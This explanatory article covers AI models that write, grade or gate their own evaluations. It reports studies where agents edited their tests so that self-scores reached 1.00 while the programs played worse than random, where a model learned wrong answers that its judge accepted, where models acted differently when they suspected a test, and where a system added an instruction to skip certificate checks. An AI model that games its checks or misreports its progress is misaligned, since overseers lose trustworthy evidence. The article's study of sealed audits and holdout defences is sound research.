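# Self-confirming evaluation loops: AI models that help set the tests of their own progress and danger

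## How a model can come to write the tests it is judged by

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model inputs, apply a scoring rule to its outputs and draw a finding from the scores. Developers rely on these findings when they claim that a new version is better than the last, or that a system is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous ability or seldom behaves harmfully. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all the work of evaluation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write test questions, fix the software that runs the tests, grade answers and summarise results. Often the model doing this work is the one being tested, or one closely related to it.

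Having a model help write its own tests saves a great deal of labour, but the model's mistakes can enter the tests. A model that misunderstands a task may write the same misunderstanding into the test, and a high score then partly reflects the model's agreement with itself. When developers repeatedly use such scores to decide what to keep, the result is a self-confirming loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the phrase for systems in which the generator of answers and the evaluator share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so that their errors correlate. The loop can also involve parts of a test other than the grading, so it helps to separate an evaluation into its parts first.

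### The parts of an evaluation

The evaluation instrument is everything that turns a model's behaviour into a finding: the definition of what the test measures, the test items, the software, the grader, the threshold and the summary. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contains much of the working vocabulary. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, for instance to run code and read files, until it stops. A trial is one attempt at a task, the transcript is the full record of the attempt, and the outcome is the state of the world at the end. An agent that books flights may end its transcript with "your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

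The construct is the capability or danger that an evaluation is supposed to measure, as distinct from the score. Models now help to choose the construct. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model acts as a "scientist" that names a capability, writes a family of tasks for it and programs the scoring in Python. The scientist may also be the model under test. Even when a person picks the construct, a model may define it in detail. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from a behaviour that a researcher specifies. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour*, it first analyses that behaviour and sets the criteria for what counts as an instance of it.

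Items are the individual questions, tasks or scenarios. Bloom generates these too, many for each behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours across 16 models.

The harness is the software that runs a model or agent on the tasks and records what it does. A bug there can change a score without any change in the model, and models now do some of the debugging: Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to repair the software of that model's own evaluations. (Engineers also use "harness" for the prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent. Anthropic's guide calls this the agent harness, and some agents rewrite it themselves.)

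A grader turns an output or an outcome into a score. It can be code, a person, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades outputs. Judges sometimes accept wrong or bad outputs and sometimes reject good ones. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong or bad outputs that the judge accepts, matters most for a claim of improvement. In a test for danger, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags.

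The threshold is the rule that turns scores into a decision. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents write programs that play the video game Seaquest. Each agent tests its drafts in practice games and chooses for itself when the work is finished. Its instructions recommend replacing the current program only with one that plays better. AI systems have also made larger decisions of this kind. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks. It launched the runs, read the evaluations and chose what to keep without human involvement.

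The last step is the summary, which is often the only part a decision-maker reads. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which an agent trains language models, instructs the agent to run the benchmark, briefly summarise the metrics and note the one to three main ways the model failed. It also requires 15 randomly selected samples, each with its input, target, output and score. This is a sensible precaution because readers can check the agent's summary against cases it did not pick. Petri, another testing tool that Anthropic released, also summarises a model's behaviour in both words and numbers.

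### The steps of the loop

A model that takes part in one of these places has not thereby corrupted the test. The loop needs a particular sequence:

1. A model proposes what counts as success or as danger. The proposal may be a definition, a list of ways to fail, a scoring guide or just a choice of examples.
2. The model, or people working from its proposal, build tests. A test, rubric or metric that the judged system itself wrote or edited is a self-authored test.
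3. The developer, or the system, changes the system until it passes. The score that decides which changes to keep is the development signal.
4. Someone reads the pass as support for the proposal, and the next round starts from there.

The fault lies in the last step. A result supports a proposal only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the proposal were wrong. Here, someone has altered the system until it passes, and with enough effort it would have been about as likely to pass a poor test as a good one. Passing is therefore decent evidence that the system meets the test's definition, but hardly any evidence that the definition was right.

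The model need not intend to deceive at any step in this sequence. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit both a program and its tests. When the program passes, it may have improved, or the agent may have moved to easier samples, adopted a narrower metric, lowered its own threshold or written tests that share the program's mistaken assumption. An agent that only tries to raise its score on its own tests can end up doing any of these things, because each takes less effort than a real improvement.

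Chance is sometimes enough to create a self-confirming loop. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an agent left to itself tries a change on a handful of tasks and mistakes a random difference for an effect. The remedy there is to run the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and to return the difference with its standard error. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Tan and colleagues on training in which the reward depends on the model's own confidence. The reward is too high for mistakes that the model is sure about, so training strengthens those mistakes. The survey describes the loop as one that "needs no adversary" to arise.

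### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a system can fail in ten kinds of situation, all equally common in use. Its developer asks the model to list the kinds a test should cover, and it lists six. The system fails 5% of the time in those six kinds and 40% of the time in the other four. Even if every item on the test is fair and the grader makes no mistakes, the test gives a failure rate of 5%, while the true rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%.

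The developer now fixes the failures that the test found, which lowers the failure rate in the named kinds to 1%. Nobody works on the other four kinds, because nothing has revealed them.

| | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the six named kinds, which is the test result | 5% | 1% |
| Failure rate in the four other kinds | 40% | 40% |
| True failure rate across all ten | 19% | 16.6% |

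The system's failures have fallen by four fifths in testing but by about an eighth in use. The result is persuasive partly because some of the improvement is real.

Let *w* be the share of cases that the list covers, *R* the failure rate in those cases and *U* the rate in the rest. The test measures *R*, but the true failure rate is *wR* + (1 − *w*)*U*, so the gap between them is (1 − *w*)(*U* − *R*). In the example, the gap grows from 14 to 15.6 percentage points because every repair lowers *R* and leaves *U* unchanged. Even with a perfect test score, the true failure rate would be 16%. Adding more items of the same six kinds would make the estimate of *R* more precise but would not reduce the gap.

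An incomplete list of test situations is harmless if the model does no worse in the missing kinds of situation than in the listed ones. When the model wrote the list, though, there is reason to expect its omissions to match its weaknesses, because a model that doesn't understand a kind of situation is likely both to handle it badly and to leave it out. The strength of this connection has to be measured in each case.

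The same figures help explain several terms for the ways out of the loop and the ways they fail. A reference is a source of correct verdicts that does not depend on the tested model, such as executed code, known answers or expert labels. An audit measures the claimed improvement or danger and is not used to choose the changes. If the developer had drawn a random sample of cases from real use and had experts label the failures, that audit would have given a result near 19%. A sealed test is an audit whose items, rules and detailed scores the tested system cannot see or change.

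Sealing alone would not have protected this developer, because an audit with fresh, secret items from the same six kinds would have agreed with the first test at every stage. The development signal and the audit would have had the same systematic error, a shared bias, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

Suppose next that the model adds one of the missing kinds to its list after the repairs. The test result jumps from 1% to about 6.6%, although the system has not changed. This is criterion drift, a change in scores that comes from the evaluator rather than the system. Here the result looks worse because the test has improved. A developer could have caught the weakness earlier by planting known faults outside the list and seeing whether the test detected them. This is an admissibility check, a requirement that an instrument must meet before its results may count as evidence.

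### What sets the loop apart from other faults in testing

Test scores also mislead for other reasons, which need different remedies. The best known is leaked test data. Answers to published tests appear online and enter the training data, so a model can recite what it should have worked out. This inflates its score, as Anthropic notes in the system card (the safety and performance report) for Claude Opus 4.6. In the invented example, a leak would make the 5% too low even for the six named kinds. Testing the model on new items of those kinds would expose the leak, but it would not fix the self-confirming loop, because the 5% was correct for the cases it covered.

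A system can also game a fixed test. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained a small language model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The reward came from a model judge that did not change during training, and the researchers tried four prompts for it. Under three of them, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's scores diverged from those of a formal checker. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the scores continued to agree, and the model improved by about 20% over its starting level, similar to its gain when the formal checker supplied the reward. A model can evidently be a usable judge of its own work on a task where checking is easier than solving, but the researchers needed the formal checker to tell which prompt was sound.

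In that experiment, the judge stayed fixed while the model found the judge's weaknesses. Guo and colleagues distinguish this from a self-improving agent that writes its own tests, where the tests change along with the agent. An engineer who corrects flaws in a fixed test makes some progress, but corrections written by the system being tested may have the same flaws.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Good conduct in the test is then weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere, however well the testers chose their definition and items. In the example, the model would fail 5% of the time in the test and more often in use, for the same six kinds. The loop can occur without this difference in behaviour. A single evaluation can have all of these faults at once, and fixing one can leave the rest in place.

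### From human pruning to self-evaluation

Self-improving programs relied on an outside judge even before language models existed. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

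Language models took over parts of that role within about two years. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which used models to write test items. Grading followed in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* compared model judges with 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users. It found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That figure did much to justify the method, but it is an average over chatbot answers and gives little indication of whether a judge makes mistakes on the same questions as the model it grades.

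In January 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) described a model that judged its own answers during training. The work started from Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and a small set of human-written examples. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and the improved model repeated the procedure. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a public leaderboard rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The scores it assigned also came to match human rankings better, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The self-assigned scores were the development signal, and the leaderboard served as an audit, although the leaderboard's judge was another language model,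 GPT-4.

By 2025, copies of a single model could write the problems, solve them and grade the solutions. In a second experiment, Simonds and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write and solve integration problems, while an unchanged copy of the original model graded the solutions. The trained model reached 43% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which they report as an 8% improvement. People checked the final answers by hand, so this result doesn't depend on the model's own grading. The qualifying exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is fewer than two problems.

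Model-assisted tests can also be better than the ones they replace. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) worked with an agent that rewrites its own harness and needs a way to decide which rewrites to keep. They used a language model in an evolutionary search for small, strong sets of tests. These tests rejected 59.9% of the rewrites that changed the program's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the tests that came with the code, and raised false alarms in 4.0% of cases.

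Some researchers now treat self-evaluation as a standing part of how models develop. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) include "autonomous evaluation" in their scheme of a self-improving system, arguing that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and that human evaluation cannot keep up. The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues shows that a large body of current research studies self-evaluation. Of its 1,250 papers on self-improvement, 318 concern self-evaluation, and 82% of those appeared in 2026. That percentage does not measure growth, because the survey favours recent work and 74% of all its papers date from 2026.

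### Four views of the model's part

Researchers disagree about how much of this work a model should do when it or its successor is being evaluated. Guo and colleagues would let an agent keep writing tests for its own use, provided that at least one test that can reject a change is outside its control. Others want the evaluator to improve along with the system. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) does this by keeping the objective fixed for one stretch of the search and allowing it to change before the next. A more permissive position is that a model may help test itself as long as other evidence is used to check the result. This fits the way Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's results with labels they had assigned by hand. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, because evaluation helps shape the definition of the capability being tested.

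## The view that the deciding test must be outside the system's control

Guo and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They would let an agent write tests but not control the one that decides whether a change stays. Their case rests first on an experiment.

### Ten rounds of rewriting a program and its tests

The experiment uses old Atari video games. Each run begins with a weak program for playing one game and a file of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the code, the visible feedback and its test results, then submits new versions of both files. The researchers record a self-score and a hidden score. The self-score, between 0 and 1, comes from the model's own tests and is usually the share of tests passed. The hidden score is what the program earns in the game, averaged over five hidden random seeds with six full episodes each. The hidden evaluation also changes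 the game slightly, for instance by sometimes repeating the program's last action. The model is never shown the hidden results, and they do not affect which changes are kept.

Seven models worked on five games without any protection. All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the final program did worse than random play. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 on Breakout, where its program scored 7.4 against a human reference of 30.5. It also gave itself 1.00 on Seaquest, where its program scored 0 and random play scores about 68.

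A self-score of 1.00 means that the program passed the tests in the file, which may be easy, not that it plays at a human level. More seriously, the self-scores do not separate good programs from bad ones. On Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini-3-Flash's program had a self-score of 0.81 and scored 1,572, while Qwen3.6-Plus's program had a higher self-score of 0.93 but scored 180, well below random play.

The agents failed in two ways. Some never discovered a useful way to play, although their tests were passing. On Pong, six of the seven models finished at −21, the lowest possible score. Others found a useful way to play but lost it in later edits. In one run, a program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 on Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout.

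According to Guo and colleagues, weaker agents tend to overwrite strategies that worked while keeping easy tests, whereas stronger agents retain their strategies better but test them under conditions unlike those of real use. The claim that stronger agents retain strategies better is doubtful. In a smaller comparison on Breakout, GPT-5.5 lost an average of 9.5 points between its best program and its last one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 5.8. MiniMax-M2.7 lost only 2.3, but its best programs averaged under 4 points, so its scores could not fall much.

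Similar gaps appear outside video games. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while the model's accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. It also describes a study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, although the robot never completed the target task.

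### What the agent's own evidence can settle

One might hope to close the gap by having the agent check itself more carefully. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. Divide candidate changes into good ones, which keep or improve real performance, and bad ones, which lower it. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of everything the agent can see when a candidate is good, and P₋ the distribution when it is bad. Any rule that accepts or rejects on this evidence has a false-rejection probability α (it turns down a good candidate) and a false-acceptance probability β (it lets a bad one through). For every such rule,

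α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 if good and bad candidates look exactly alike and 1 if the evidence is always enough to tell them apart.

To prove this, let *A* be the set of observations on which the rule accepts. Then α = 1 − P₊(*A*) and β = P₋(*A*), so α + β = 1 − [P₊(*A*) − P₋(*A*)]. The bracketed difference cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference.

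If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Suppose good candidates pass the agent's tests 95% of the time and bad ones 75%, and the test results are the only evidence. Accepting every candidate that passes would reject 5% of the good candidates and accept 75% of the bad. A stricter rule could lower the second figure only by raising the first at least as much. Further analysis of the same evidence would not help, because the formula already covers every possible rule.

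As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the limit is severe only when good and bad candidates look alike to the agent. An agent that can run a proof checker, or compare its answers with known ones, may have evidence with a distance close to 1, and then the formula rules out almost nothing. The formula doesn't give the distance for any real task. The flat self-scores suggest that the distance is small for these games, but that is an inference from one part of the evidence the agents could see. An outside signal helps only if it separates good candidates from bad ones better than the agent's evidence already does.

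### The sealed acceptance procedure

The remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent goes on writing tests and using them to find bugs, but the tests no longer decide anything. One round runs as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and the surrounding software makes basic validity checks.
2. The agent's tests score the new program. The software logs the result for later analysis.
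3. A hidden audit runs both the new program and the incumbent, which is the last accepted version, on a fixed set of game situations. These situations appear neither in training, nor in the agent's tests, nor in the final evaluation. The audit is ordinary code that plays the game and reads the score, with no model judge involved.
4. The software accepts the new program unless it does clearly worse. If the incumbent scores *b* and the candidate *c*, the candidate passes when *c* ≥ *b* − δ. The allowance δ is either a fixed minimum or a fixed fraction of *b*, whichever is larger.
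5. After a rejection, the software restores the incumbent program together with its tests. In either case the agent receives one bit of information, accept or reject.

Each feature blocks one way of getting a false pass. The agent cannot pick easy situations because it does not choose them. It cannot tailor a program to situations it has never seen, or optimize for an audit score it never learns. The rollback keeps a damaged program from becoming the starting point for the next round.

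The allowance δ reduces the chance that a good program fails the audit through bad luck, but it also lets performance decline slowly. If the allowance were 10% (an invented figure), a program with an audit score of 14 could be replaced by one scoring 12.6, then by one scoring 11.3, and the score could fall to about 4.9 after ten replacements. Acceptance under SEAL therefore means that a program is not clearly worse than the last version, but it may not be better.

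### Six acceptance rules compared

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with five alternatives on Breakout. The first had no protection. In the second, the agent could change its tests only to make them stricter. The third required the program to beat a trivial baseline in a check that the agent wrote. The fourth used the agent's own tests as the gate but, like SEAL, kept the last accepted version after a rejection. The fifth was SEAL with a leak, in which the agent learned the audit scores as well as the verdict. The table gives the average final game score over three runs. The number after the ± sign is half the difference between the highest and lowest runs.

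| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial baseline | Self-test gate with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with scores leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
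| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

The two rules that constrain only the agent's own tests did not help overall. Each left four of the six models with a lower average than no protection. Neither rule checks whether the new program is worse than the old one. An agent can make its tests stricter on situations that rarely occur in the real game, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while being much worse than the old one.

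SEAL had a higher average than no protection for every model, but there were only three runs and the results varied widely. For Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the best and worst runs under SEAL were 52 points apart, so that model's result alone is weak evidence. The agreement across models is more persuasive, because if SEAL made no difference, it would have the higher average for all six models only about one time in 64.

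It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from putting the audit *outside* the agent's control. The table does not hold the number of proposals equal, so Guo and colleagues ran a further pilot with four models that did. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and rollback, and 15.4 with SEAL. The gate controlled by the agent's own tests therefore achieved 6.2 points of SEAL's 7.7-point gain, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did marginally better with that gate than with SEAL. However, the pilot reports no spreads, and GPT-5.5 scored 19.9 under the self-test gate, compared with 7.2 in the main comparison. Still, the experiments provide stronger evidence for letting the system reject and undo changes than for having an outsider decide.

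The effect of keeping the scores secret varied by model. The leak made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the difference for Gemini-3-Flash was small compared with the spread. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and GPT-5.5 scored much lower with the leak. An agent has little time to learn from leaked scores in ten rounds, so this comparison may understate the danger for a longer process.

The results on three other games also favor SEAL, which beat no protection in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and lost one. Some of the wins are slight. GPT-5.5 averaged 801 on Ms. Pac-Man with SEAL and 779 without, with half-ranges in the hundreds. Both ties were on Pong, where the programs stayed at −21. The gate couldn't help there because it only preserves good programs that the agent has already written.

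The audit can also rank two programs wrongly. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the final hidden evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which left the mistake in place and performance at 13.8. The audit did keep out much worse programs, with audit scores between 5.7 and 8.0.

### Why a sealed test wears out

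Sealing protects a test best the first time someone uses it. Every verdict depends partly on the particular items in the test, so an agent that uses past verdicts to plan its next change has begun to adapt to those items. Statisticians met this problem well before self-improving agents existed, when they used holdout sets, the data an analyst puts aside to check a model. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the usual guarantee requires the model to be independent of the holdout data, and that this independence ends as soon as anyone changes the model because of a holdout score.

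In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the effect can be. They generated random data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst first picked the variables that seemed to correlate with the label in both the training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples. The analyst then combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% accuracy on the same holdout set. Checking each variable against the holdout set seemed sensible, but it selected variables that correlated with the label there by coincidence.

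A test stays reliable for longer if it returns less information. Dwork and colleagues prove that if *k* bits are enough to describe all the answers so far, the chance that the next check misleads is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data. With yes-or-no verdicts, nine answers have been given by the tenth round, so there are at most 512 possible histories. A check that would be wrong once in 100,000 times on fresh data is then wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. Over 200 rounds, the factor would be enormous if every sequence of answers were possible, but if at most three of the answers can be "accept", there are only about 1.3 million possible sequences. A gate that seldom accepts therefore leaks much less information than one that accepts often. This counts against SEAL's lenient rule in a long process, because SEAL accepts every candidate that is not clearly worse.

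The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues built into an algorithm called Thresholdout, works on the same principle. The analyst has free access to the training data but queries the holdout set through the algorithm. If the training and holdout results are close, the algorithm returns the training figure, which tells the analyst almost nothing new. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single data point on an answer. An analyst may ask a huge number of questions, but the number of times the holdout set can expose a misleading result grows only with about the square of its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a related mechanism that gives only yes-or-no answers,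 never an estimate.

Public competitions face this problem because hundreds of teams submit models to one leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how easily a team can exploit this. The team submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance and submits the majority vote among them. The vote matches the leaderboard's hidden labels more often than chance, but it predicts other data no better than chance. The paper's Ladder mechanism releases a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With ordinary scoring, the worst-case error in the scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundredfold increase in submissions makes it ten times as large. With the Ladder, an increase from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the bound on the error by only about a quarter.

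These are worst cases, and overfitting can be milder in ordinary use. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest run by the company Kaggle, the rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to the ordinary leaderboard. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that larger studies of Kaggle and of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, also found less overfitting than the theory allows. But an automated agent can make proposals far faster than people can, so evidence from human contestants may not apply to it.

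### A promotion rule for long searches

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, adapt these ideas to self-improving systems. Their rule, REUSE, lets a system consult one fixed evaluation set repeatedly. It guarantees, with a probability the user chooses (say 95%), that all candidates that replace the incumbent over the entire run are real improvements.

The system that proposes changes learns only which candidate won promotion, if any. To judge a candidate on pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE ignores the tasks on which candidate and incumbent have the same result. On the rest, it counts the candidate's wins and asks how likely so many would be if each were a coin toss. The candidate passes only if that probability is below a limit that tightens as the search goes on. The limit has to cover selection among several candidates in a round, repeated testing over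 many rounds, and the adaptation of later candidates to earlier verdicts. Sun and colleagues handle adaptation by counting every history of verdicts that could have occurred. Once a history is fixed, the next candidate no longer depends on the evaluation data, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for it. With *K* candidates per round, an overall error limit α and *p* earlier promotions, each comparison in round *t* receives

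δ = α · *w* · *v* / [C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*ᵖ⁺¹].

C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to place the earlier promotions among the earlier rounds, and each promotion could have gone to any of *K* candidates. The weights *w* = 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] and *v* = 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)] keep the total over all rounds within α. By default, half of δ goes to the test itself and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

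With eight candidates per round and an error limit of 5%, a candidate whose results differ from the incumbent's on 100 tasks must win at least 67 of them in the first round. In round 20, after two promotions, such a candidate must win at least 82. Small but real improvements will often fail this test, and only a larger evaluation set can reduce the share of wins required.

The standard for promotion has to tighten somewhat, because even a pass-or-fail answer reveals something about the hidden tasks. Sun and colleagues prove this by constructing an adversary that gives each candidate a small real improvement and a quirk that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, with no effect on average. The improvement is sized so that the candidate is promoted only if the quirk happens to help on the hidden tasks. Each promotion therefore identifies a helpful quirk. The adversary then combines these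 quirks in a candidate with no real improvement, and this candidate passes too. For a broad class of acceptance rules, the only defence is a standard that rises fast enough with the number of promotions. SEAL's allowance does not tighten in this way, which probably matters little over ten rounds but could matter a great deal over a thousand.

In the experiment, a small language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest type from terrain data. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with 30 runs for each size of evaluation set. The researchers counted a promotion as false if the new version was no better on 50,000 further examples that no method used. With an evaluation set of 2,000 examples, the worst of the competing methods made 89 false promotions out of 429 (20.7%), while REUSE made none out of 97.

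False promotions did little damage to the final programs. The method that always promotes the best-scoring candidate made 75 false promotions and still ended with an improvement of 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. But it overstated its progress by an average of 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. The main benefit of REUSE's stricter rule in this task was a more accurate record of what had improved.

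The experiment does not show that adaptation to past verdicts caused the false promotions. A simple Bonferroni rule, which divides the permitted error equally among the comparisons and makes no correction for adaptation, also made no false promotions at either size. Its strictness limited the improvement to 2.35 points with 2,000 examples, but with 10,000 the improvement reached 6.90. Part of REUSE's advantage seems to come instead from its proposer, which built up changes in a draft using separate development data and submitted the draft only when it looked clearly better on that data. In follow-up runs with the same settings, REUSE consulted the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that consulted the set in every round also avoided false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs. The evidence also comes from a single classification task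 with a weak proposer, and Sun and colleagues leave coding agents and the later training stages of language models to future work.

### Work that no program can score

SEAL needs a program that can score the work, and REUSE needs a score for each task. Games, code with hidden tests and forest data provide such a score, but a research report, medical advice or a model's honesty under pressure does not. For work without such a score, the view that an outsider must decide does not specify who or what the outsider should be.

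Human experts are the obvious choice, but their time limits the size of the test. Suppose experts grade 200 cases, and the old and new systems differ on 20 of them. Under the first-round limit in the example above, the new system would have to win at least 18 of the 20, a lead of 8 percentage points across all 200 cases. Most single changes to a system are unlikely to help that much. A developer could save up many changes and test them together, as in the drafts in REUSE, but would then not know which of them helped.

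A model judge is cheaper, but one from the same family as the judge that guided the changes can reintroduce shared bias into the audit, even if the questions are secret. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat unused tasks and an independent grader as separate requirements.

An outside test also protects only the qualities it scores. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that can rewrite its own method of improvement. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A sealed audit that measured only whether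 the code worked could have accepted all of these successors.

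## The view that the evaluator should improve together with the system

Some researchers want the evaluator to improve along with the system because often no program can score a scientific paper or a mathematical proof. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* argues that a fixed test stops guiding improvement when a task has no benchmark, when each measurement is slow or provides little information, or when systems have nearly solved the benchmark or learned to game it. The name comes partly from biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors are adapting too.

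The proposal relies on a difference between producing work and judging it. No benchmark can score a newly written paper, but a developer can test a reviewing program against the many decisions people have already made to accept or reject papers. Human grades on past attempts at Olympiad problems can test an evaluator in the same way. The evaluator then scores new work that no person has read.

In one experiment, an agent wrote papers for a model reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the papers used to guide the search, so a better writer could not have scored higher. Proponents of this view conclude that the reviewer has to become stricter as the writer improves.

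### A criterion that changes only between epochs

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a search through many versions of a system. It works as follows:

1. The search keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains one or more task agents (such as a paper writer), an evaluator (such as a reviewer) and a meta-agent, which edits the code and prompts of the whole workspace, including its own. Every valid edit adds a workspace to the archive. The meta-agent cannot edit the software that runs the search and records the scores.
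2. The search runs in epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades the work of every task agent, so all of them face the same criterion.
3. Meanwhile, the search tests new versions of the evaluator on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with human or objective labels.
4. At the end of the epoch, the software compares the current evaluator with its challengers on the anchor. A challenger takes over only if its estimated accuracy is higher.
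5. After a replacement, the software erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the scores that came from executable tests. The new evaluator regrades older work when the search returns to it.

The estimate in step 4 is cautious. For an evaluator with *S* right and *F* wrong verdicts on the anchor, it is the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), the distribution of how accurate the evaluator might be, given its record. An evaluator with 8 right verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one with 75 out of 100 gets about 0.67 and wins despite its lower raw accuracy.

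The rule limits how much worse a replacement can be. Let *Q* be an evaluator's exact accuracy on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the old evaluator's, and each may be off by η, so

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η.

This guarantee covers only accuracy on the anchor. If the anchor is small or biased, an evaluator can become more accurate on it and still become worse at judging the work the search produces.

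The erasure in step 5 matters too. In a control run without it, scores from retired reviewers piled up, the ranking of agents barely moved after a replacement, and eventually the replacements stopped. Regrading adds limited computation because each epoch ends after twice as many evaluations as the one before. Even if the software regraded everything at every checkpoint, the total would be at most twice the search budget.

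This design keeps part of what Guo and colleagues ask for, because the system does not control the anchor, and the anchor determines which evaluator takes over. But the outside test in SEAL checks the work itself, while the outside test in this design checks only the judge when the work is a paper or proof.

### Results in coding and paper writing

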